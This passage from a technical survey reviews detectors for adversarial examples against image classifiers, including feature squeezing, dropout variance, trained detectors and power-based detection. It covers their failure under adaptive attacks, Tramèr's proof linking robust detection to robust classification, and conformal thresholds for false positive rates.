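*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short follow-up, reports detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues claimed success only against attackers who ignore the detector. This limit matters because *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) describes how existing attacks get past the detector at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. This would be expected if stronger attacks move images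 farther past the decision boundary.

Feature squeezing needs much less clean data than the distance-based detectors. It compares each input with altered copies of itself, so beyond the classifier's training data, it needs clean images only to set the threshold.

### Dropout and mutated networks

The disturbance can also take place inside the network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any few of them. Builders normally turn it off once training ends. Feinman and colleagues leave it on, run the same image through the network $T$ times and measure how much the probability lists $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$ vary:

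$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big).$$

$U$ is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, summed over the classes. If a two-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on each of four passes, $U$ is 0. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, their variance is 0.0925. The other class's probability has the same variance, so $U$ is 0.185.

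*APRICOT* (2019) introduces a dataset of photographs of physical adversarial patches in real scenes and tests this score on a network that locates objects. The score did well, and combining it with kernel density helped only marginally. Many patches made the network report a different object from the one the attacker intended, which the paper takes as a sign that these predictions lay near decision boundaries. But the network's ordinary mistakes and unusual-looking objects confounded the results. Every stability test has this problem, because clean images that are hard for the network to classify also lie near a boundary.

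The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the method works only on networks with dropout, while newer designs get better results by using batch normalisation instead.

Model mutation avoids this requirement. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) proposes making many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, for instance by adding noise to the weights. The score is the label change rate, the share of mutants that disagree with the original network about the input. (*Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), from earlier the same year, mutates the input instead.)

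Running hundreds of mutants on every image would be slow, so the detector uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose that mutants change the label of a clean input with probability $p_c$ and that of an adversarial one with a higher probability $p_a$. After $n$ mutants, $z$ of which changed the label, the likelihood ratio in favour of a clean input is

$$L = \frac{p_c^{\,z}(1-p_c)^{n-z}}{p_a^{\,z}(1-p_a)^{n-z}}.$$

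With invented values of $p_c = 0.05$ and $p_a = 0.15$, every changed label divides $L$ by 3 and every unchanged one multiplies it by about 1.12. If the builders accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test stops when $L$ falls to 0.053 or rises to 19. Three changed labels in a row are enough to reject an input, but it takes 27 unchanged ones in a row to accept it. Because nearly all inputs in ordinary use are clean, most of the computing goes into accepting clean inputs.

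### Class scores under random noise

Feature squeezing measures how much the probabilities change. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) also considers the direction of the change, and uses the class scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. If an attacker has altered an image of a dog so that the model classifies it as "fish", adding random noise tends to undo part of the attack, and the score for "dog" rises relative to the score for "fish".

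Let $y$ be the predicted class, $z$ any other class and $f_y$ and $f_z$ their scores. The detector adds noise $\eta$ to the input many times and averages the shift in the gap between the two scores:

$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[\big(f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big) - \big(f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that a manipulated image scores 8 for fish and 7 for dog, and that with noise the averages are 6.5 and 8. The gap has moved from −1 to 1.5, a shift of 2.5. Whether this is a lot depends on how clean images behave, so the detector compares it with the shifts of clean images of the predicted class. If clean fish shift by 0.2 towards "dog" on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the image is 4.6 standard deviations out and the detector rejects it. (These numbers are invented as well.)

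The class with the most abnormal shift is also a good guess at the true class. Roth and colleagues used this to correct the network's answer as well as reject it, with high accuracy in their experiments. Their detector depends more on clean data than feature squeezing does. It needs a mean and a standard deviation for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 pairs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, all computed from images presumed clean.

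Roth and colleagues evaluated their test mainly against projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that pulls the image back within the budget after each step. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later defeated the test with a version of the same attack aimed at the statistics the test uses.

### Confidence when part of the image is hidden

A more recent stability test covers up parts of the image. People recognise a dog behind a lamp post, and a good classifier usually does too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at each of $n$ positions. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$, and there are $m$ classes, the score is the average entropy

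$$H(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big).$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.08, which is just below the default threshold of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97.

The formula measures how uncertain the prediction is at each position, not whether the predictions agree across positions, although Li and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much the prediction fluctuates. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 99% at half the positions and "fish" a probability of 99% at the other half, the score is still only 0.08. The detector is therefore partly a test of low confidence.

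Li and colleagues tried ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network that classified 96% of clean images correctly. The table shows results for five of the attacks, with a 7 × 7 pixel square. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
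| Fast gradient sign | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| Basic iterative | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Half the test images were clean, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The pattern fits the premise about boundaries fairly well. DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, and the detector easily catches the images it produces. Projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method can keep raising the loss after the network has misclassified the image, and Li and colleagues found that the scores of the resulting images closely resemble those of clean ones. At the setting used against the basic iterative method, the detector would reject more than half of clean images.

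Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best result. Someone building a detector has to pick one threshold without knowing which attack it will face. The detector also needs an accurate classifier. When the network's accuracy was only 80.8%, detection accuracy fell from 76% to 62% against projected gradient descent and from 96% to 78% against the saliency map attack, since a weaker network also makes uncertain predictions on many clean images.

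Li and colleagues also compare their 76% for detection with the 47% that adversarial training achieved for correct classification under the same attack. These numbers aren't comparable because they measure different things. The study reports no tests with an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs inputs to pass it. Even the iterative attacks, which weren't designed to pass the detector, came close to doing so.

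### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

In 2017, three groups treated detection as an ordinary classification problem. Each group attacked its own network, labeled the results "adversarial" and the originals "clean", and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Grosse and co-authors gave the original network an extra class for adversarial images. Gong and co-authors trained a separate network on the images, and Metzen and co-authors attached a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers.

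Such a detector can learn any regularity that separates the two sets, including one specific to a particular attack. For example, the fast gradient sign method moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. A detector trained on its output may learn to detect that pattern, but the saliency map attack changes only a few pixels and doesn't produce it. Training doesn't ensure that the detector will recognize attacks it has never seen, and Carlini and Wagner soon designed attacks that got past all three detectors.

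Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, try to reduce this dependence by restricting what the detector can see. They describe each image by only 51 numbers:

- nine summarise its frequencies, such as the share of energy in fine detail;
- 39 describe its brightness gradients, including a histogram of their directions;
- two measure edges and texture;
- one measures how far the image deviates from a set of normal reference images.

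A small classifier then makes the decision, so the detector needs no access to the network it protects. Its designers trained and tested it on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner, and on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet photographs.

The best version, which uses decision trees, reached an accuracy of 99.5% to 99.85% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When the attacks differed, its average accuracy was between 92.4% and 98.1%, depending on the training attack. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran an older detector that clusters the on-off patterns of a network's units, and its accuracy dropped from above 98% to about 85%. This is fairly direct evidence that trained detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, though the loss varies a good deal with the design.

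The worst result for the 51 features was 86.17%, from a small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC on the same test images was 0.992, so it still ranked nearly every manipulated image above nearly every clean one, but the threshold it had learned from Carlini–Wagner images was wrong for DAmageNet. Setting the threshold on clean images alone might have recovered much of the loss.

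Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate an image from its adversarial version. Let $\phi(x)$ be the 51 numbers for the clean image and $\phi(x')$ those for the altered one. Their classifier takes its weights from the difference between the two:

$$w = \phi(x') - \phi(x), \qquad b = -w^{\top}\phi(x) - \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2.$$

The clean image then gets $-\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ and the altered one $+\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, so the signs differ. But this works for any two distinct points, and the weights change with every pair. A detector needs one set of weights for all images, and it doesn't have the clean original. So the support for the method comes from the experiments, which don't include an adaptive attacker who tries to keep the 51 numbers normal.

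### Moving a trained detector to a new network

Many trained detectors use feature vectors from the inner layers of the classifier they protect. Replacing the classifier changes these vectors and may make the detector useless. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found that a detector reused unchanged on a new network had an average AUROC of 0.299, well below chance.

Their remedy is to keep the part of the detector that makes the decision and retrain only the layers that connect it to the classifier. The detector takes features from four stages of the classifier and compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers. It computes how similar the lists are to one another, then passes the lists and similarities to a small network, which returns the probability of an attack. For a new classifier, the builders freeze this small network and train new compression layers. They also run each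 image through the old classifier and use its features to correct the new ones, changing each number by at most 0.1.

The adapted detector reached an average AUROC of 0.877 across three image datasets and three changes of network, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Its advantage was largest when the new network was MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different design (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). The adapted detector also requires the old network to run alongside the new one while the detector is in use.

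Unlike the two studies from 2025, this one includes adaptive attackers. All four of its test attacks look for a change $\xi$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x+\xi),\, y\big) - L_{\mathrm{det}}\big(r(x+\xi),\, \text{clean}\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $r$ is the detector's output and $y$ is the true class. The first term rewards the attacker for fooling the classifier and the second for making the detector answer "clean". The attacks did fool the classifier, whose accuracy fell to 9%. The AUROC of 0.877 is thus a tougher result than most of the higher figures from other studies. At a fixed threshold, however, the detector's accuracy was only 70.8%. The attacks also gave both terms equal weight throughout, and a determined attacker would try other weights. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for stronger adaptive tests.

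### Power consumption as a signal

Some builders can't look inside the network. A car manufacturer, for instance, may buy a vision model as a sealed program on a chip. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, point out that the manufacturer can still measure how much power the chip draws, which depends on the numbers the chip is processing.

They put a resistor in the supply line of a microcontroller and recorded the voltage across it while the chip computed the network's last layer. They then filtered out most of the noise. For each class, they recorded about a hundred benign inputs, picked one recording as a template and correlated the others with it to learn how closely benign recordings usually match. At test time, the detector correlates the new recording with the template for the predicted class. A one-sample t-test turns the result into a p-value, and the detector rejects the input if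 the p-value is below 0.00001. Like kernel density, this method compares the input with clean inputs of the predicted class.

Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and spoken commands, with clean inputs and three kinds of attack. The detector was correct on 318,360 of 318,400 inputs and raised no false alarms. All 40 errors were missed attacks. A complete check took about 2.6 milliseconds on the chip, including just under one millisecond for the classification. The templates fit only one combination of chip and model, and the builders have to record new ones after an update or as the hardware ages.

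The study includes an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold, but this attacker is fairly limited. It starts with a strong attack and weakens it until the detector accepts the input. In every run, the attack was by then too weak to fool the network. A more capable attacker would keep the attack strong and shape it to produce a normal recording. That may be feasible, because the arithmetic in the last layer depends only on the feature vector that reaches it. If the attacker can give an image of a dog the feature vector of a real fish, the chip should draw power much as it does for a fish. Paul and Zuzak's threat model allows attackers with full access to the model, who could attempt this, but their experiments don't test it.

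## Do detectors work against an attacker who knows about them?

Detectors do best when the training and reference data are clean and the attacker doesn't know there is a detector. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), for example, reports detecting more than 97% of adversarial examples, and often about 99%, while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean inputs. Its tests covered images, audio and text, with up to twelve attacks. Most published figures come from these conditions. According to *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), researchers mostly test detectors against attackers who have no information about them.

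An adaptive attacker, who does know about the detector, has one more condition to meet. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad C(x') \ne C(x), \qquad s(x') \le \tau,$$

where the last condition means that the detector accepts it. The attacker optimises against the classifier and the detector together, as if they were one larger model. The extra condition rules out some images that would otherwise have worked. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to adjust, and the detector usually reduces all of them to a single score, so many images may remain.

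### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows its design and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. The resulting images often transfer, meaning they also fool the original detector.

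Carlini and Wagner also measured how much each attack had to change the image. A detector that adaptive attackers can evade may still be useful if it forces them to make changes that people notice.

The clearest failure was a network that Grosse and co-authors had retrained with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that didn't account for it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the mean $L_2$ distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The network had learned to recognise adversarial examples made for the original network, but attackers could still find new ones that fooled it.

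The table compares this detector with three others. The distances are averages over successful attacks.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when the attacker is unaware of it | Distance with no detector | Distance when evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Small network on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
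| Variance under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Kernel density did worse on CIFAR-10 than its designers' tests had suggested. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so the detector rated it as more normal, even though the attacker had made no attempt to evade detection. On MNIST, evading the detector required changing images by a mean distance of 3.81, at which people may begin to notice the change. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did just as well as one with full knowledge, so keeping the reference data secret would have protected this detector very little.

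Another of the ten detectors, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a quirk of its clean data. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The last patterns had unusually large weights in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always zero until an attack changes them. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could leave the border unchanged.

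Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 attacks made without knowledge of it, and it still caught 60% of the examples from their first adaptive attack. They worked out why that attack had failed, changed what it optimised, and then succeeded 98% of the time. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because of its own design rather than because the detector is robust. The successful attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an attack on the unprotected network, but people still couldn't see the difference.

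Later defences have a similar record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 only obscured the gradients that attackers follow. Tramèr and co-authors then broke all thirteen defences they examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Both sets of defences included some that were not detectors.

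### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large, if computing time doesn't matter. This suggests that these failures happened because detection is hard in itself, rather than because researchers hadn't yet found the right detector.

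In his proof, the detector includes the classifier that it protects, so it answers each input with either a class or a rejection. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two requirements:

- it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly;
- it either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

Without the requirement to accept $x$, a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

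Now suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and submits the result, $\hat x$. Tramèr's classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If there is none, it guesses.

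If the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, this procedure always gives the right label. When the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. When it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

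$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore correct at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

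Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image to which the classifier gives a different label. If the classifier is robust on a clean image, it labels every image within $\varepsilon/2$ correctly, so the detector accepts the clean image. Suppose that an attacker moves this image by up to $\varepsilon$ and the classifier mislabels the result. The point halfway between the two images is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean one, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image and has a different label, so the detector rejects the altered image. (Tramèr states this for any way of measuring distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances always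 provide.) Accuracy on clean images is lower, because the detector rejects or mislabels every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust.

Two invented claims about CIFAR-10 illustrate this. The first is that a defence classifies 90% of images correctly under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 4/255. The second is that a defence that may also reject images achieves 90% under changes of up to 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have doubted the first claim. The second would have been harder to judge, because detectors had no such benchmark. By his theorem, the two claims are equivalent if one ignores computing time.

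### Twelve implausible detectors out of fourteen

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported error rates, he estimated the share of images on which the detector was robust as at least

$$1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} - R,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. One detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an $L_2$ distance of up to 4. It was therefore robust on at least 56% of images by its designers' figures, which implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of managed 10%.

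Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than any that existed. The table shows five whose methods earlier sections describe.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
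| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The numbers are implausible mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats success against those as an approximation to success against every attack within the same distance. This is a little unfair to designers who, like Xu and colleagues, claimed success only against attackers unaware of the detector. Still, his analysis shows that figures from fixed attacks almost certainly don't hold in the worst case.

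The test can't vindicate a detector either. Roth and colleagues' figures were modest enough to pass it, and other researchers still defeated their detector.

### What the proof leaves open

The constructed classifier would be too slow to use, because it has to search all the images around each rejected input, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if no fast, robust classifier exists.

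Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this quality would be surprising. He points out that adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that researchers lack data. Unlimited computing time at test time wouldn't obviously help with that, though he concedes that nobody knows for certain.

Certified defences, whose accuracy under attack is mathematically guaranteed, give some further support. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in his comparison was right on 39% of images at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached almost the same figure, 37%, at twice the distance, 8/255. This is consistent with the theorem. So a detector may well cope with changes twice as large as a classifier can, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the early papers reported.

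The theorem also assumes that inputs arrive one at a time and that the model is already fixed. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender uses the unlabelled test inputs to adapt the model. It applies Tramèr's results to show that the combination needs less training data to reach a given level of robustness.

### The CIFAR-10 benchmark in 2026

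The best classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. In April 2026 its top model had 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the first adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues and 0.0% for an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the highest score, but RobustBench notes that a stronger attack reduced that model to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 74.97% for a model that isn't on the leaderboard.

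By Tramèr's theorem, claiming that a detector achieves more than about 75% at 16/255 amounts to claiming a new record for robust classification. Lee and colleagues' figure still looks implausible eight years later because it implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, and the best classifiers fall short of that even at 8/255, where the attacker is limited to smaller changes.

Accuracy under attack may also have a ceiling well below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the 73.71% model, showed people the attacked images that the model got wrong. It estimates that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming they would get the rest right. The study was small, but everyone in it did much worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so some of these attacks may change what the picture appears to show.

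Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images, which is one reason to want a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On average, the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

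### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner drew several rules from their ten cases. Designers should test against the strongest known attacks and show that attackers who know about the detector also fail. Testing against the fast gradient sign method is not enough, because many detectors that catch it miss stronger attacks. Designers should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, or the whole ROC curve, since a detector can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. They should test on more than MNIST and publish their code, which seven of the ten had not done. Tramèr would also have them report the share of images on which the detector is robust, and compare it with that of the best classifiers at half the distance.

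Neither Li and colleagues (2025) nor Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their detectors against an adaptive attacker, which is the most important test under these rules. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) come much closer to meeting the rules. They ran adaptive attacks on four standard detectors, aiming each attack at the detector's own score and allowing changes of up to 8/255. One detector uses the classifier's highest class probability, and another uses an "energy" calculated from all the class scores. The other two use feature vectors, one with logistic regression and the other with a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features.

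All four detectors failed, missing 97% to 100% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs). On CIFAR-10 every AUROC was below 0.04, which means the detectors nearly always rated attack images as less suspicious than clean ones.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it on attacks designed to fool both networks, and the detector rejects an input when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the share of successful attacks that evaded detection fell to 57% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on STL-10. Nearly all of the gain came from training against adaptive attacks, which *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* had already advocated for detectors. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share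 that evaded detection from 53.8% to 99.8%.

The verifier did much worse against an attack that limited the $L_2$ distance instead of the largest pixel change. On CIFAR-10, 96% of those attacks got through, about the same as if the detector had rejected 5% of inputs at random. The $L_2$ attack was also allowed to change CIFAR-10 images more. It could move an image by a distance of 3.0, whereas changing every value by 8/255 moves it by only 1.74. On STL-10, only 38% of the $L_2$ attacks got through. Photographs in that dataset normally measure 96 × 96 pixels, so changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by 5.2, and a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight.

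A robust classifier looks at least as good as the verifier on attacked images. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained 18-layer network, similar in design to the one in this study, that labels 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The verifier stopped 43% of successful attacks with the same budget. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it fits Tramèr's view that detection is not an easy alternative to robust classification. The verifier has an advantage on clean images, because the classifier it protects labels 93% of them correctly, compared with 86% for the robust network.

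### Attackers who know less

A defender can object that few real attackers have a copy of the model and its detector. Someone attacking a commercial service may see only its answers, and would then have to find an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different images. A stateful detector looks for these repeated attempts by storing past inputs and checking whether new ones are suspiciously similar to them.

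*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a stateful detector against OARS, an attack designed to evade such detectors. OARS succeeded only by adding substantial noise to the images. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same because the detector's criteria are so strict. It also notes that some attacks on stateful detectors assume information that an attacker with only query access wouldn't have. The result is encouraging, but the paper generalizes from one attack to all adaptive attacks. The dropout detector withstood the first adaptive attack that Carlini and Wagner tried, but not a later one.

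An attacker can also avoid sending suspicious queries by working on a substitute network. Carlini and Wagner tried this on MNIST by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. With no detector in place, images made on the attacker's network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.1 from the originals. When both sides trained their networks with the extra class for attacks, the success rate was again 98%, at a distance of 5.3. A direct attack using the defender's parameters needed a distance of only 2.05, so lacking those parameters increased the distance much more than the detector did.

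These attackers knew how the defender had trained the network and had data of similar size and quality. Not every attacker will have that knowledge and data. The high detection rates from zero-knowledge tests are a better guide to how well a detector works against people who run published attack tools unchanged and don't suspect there is a detector, provided that those tests used strong attacks.

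## Why does a detector need clean reference data?

Ideally, one would judge whether an input is an attack by knowing how often clean inputs look like it and how often attacks do. Detectors rely heavily on clean data because builders can collect it to learn the first frequency, but they can't learn the second in advance, since the attacker decides what to send.

### The best test when both distributions are known

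Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of the input $x$ among clean inputs and $p_1(x)$ its probability among attacks. The likelihood-ratio test rejects $x$ when

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > t.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, no other test with the same false positive rate detects more attacks. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a camera produces three kinds of picture:

| Picture | Share of clean inputs | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio |
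|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 15% | 0.17 |
| Grainy | 5% | 75% | 15 |
| Blurred | 5% | 10% | 2 |

A builder who can accept a false positive rate of 5% should reject the grainy pictures, which catches 75% of attacks. Rejecting the blurred pictures instead would cause just as many false alarms but catch only 10% of attacks. A builder who has only clean data has no reason to choose one over the other, because grainy and blurred pictures each make up 5% of that data.

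Density-based detectors avoid this problem with an assumption that their designers seldom state, which is that attacks are spread evenly over all possible inputs. In that case $p_1$ would be the same everywhere, the ratio $p_1/p_0$ would be highest where $p_0$ is lowest, and the best test would be to reject whatever is rare among clean inputs. Kernel density estimation applies roughly this test to feature vectors. The assumption fails against an adaptive attacker, who aims for feature vectors that are common among clean inputs.

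A detector trained on generated attacks estimates the likelihood ratio, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the builders guessed what the attacker would do. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Ma and colleagues' dimensionality detector on ImageNet photographs. The detector had an AUROC of 0.98 against projected gradient descent when it was trained on that attack, but 0.53, close to chance, when the attack was left out of the training set.

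### Three uses of clean data

Builders can use clean data in three ways when making a detector. They use it to fit a description of normal inputs, such as class means or an autoencoder. If they train the detector on attack examples, they need clean examples as the other class. They also need the scores of clean inputs to set the threshold.

| Detector | Description of normal inputs | Clean half of a training set | Threshold |
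|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Yes | Only when combined with another score | Yes |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Class scores under random noise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity filter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variance under dropout | No | Only when combined with another score | Yes |
| Feature squeezing | No | No | Yes |
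| Classifiers trained on generated attacks | Usually not | Yes | Often learned in training |

Using the same clean images to train a detector and to set its threshold can make it reject too many new clean images. An autoencoder, for example, usually reproduces its training images better than new ones, so a threshold set on the training images will be too low. Yun and colleagues avoid this by dividing their clean data. Their detector needs many clean images but no attack examples. It measures how well the feature vectors of earlier layers can be reconstructed from that of the last layer, and how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed. They fit it on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and use another 5,000 to learn the normal range of each score so that they can combine the two. They set the threshold on a further 5,000 and check the false positive rate on 5,000 more.

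### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a threshold with a guaranteed false positive rate. Take $n$ clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the builders didn't use to design the score $s$. For a new input $x$,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator is the number of reference scores at least as high as the new one, plus one for the new input itself. With 99 reference scores, three of which are at least as high, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04. A detector with a target false positive rate of 5% rejects every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, so it would reject this one.

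The guarantee requires the reference inputs and new clean inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. The score of a new clean input is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the detector rejects the input with 5% probability. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any score and any distribution of clean inputs.

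The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a useless score. If $s(x)$ were a random number, the detector would still reject 5% of clean inputs, but it would also reject only 5% of attacks. The guarantee also assumes that the reference data is clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that attack inputs in the reference data usually inflate the p-values, which makes other attacks harder to detect.

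### How much clean data a threshold needs

With $n$ clean reference inputs, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 99 inputs this is 0.01, so a detector with a target false positive rate of 0.1% would never reject anything. It needs at least 999 to reject even the most extreme input.

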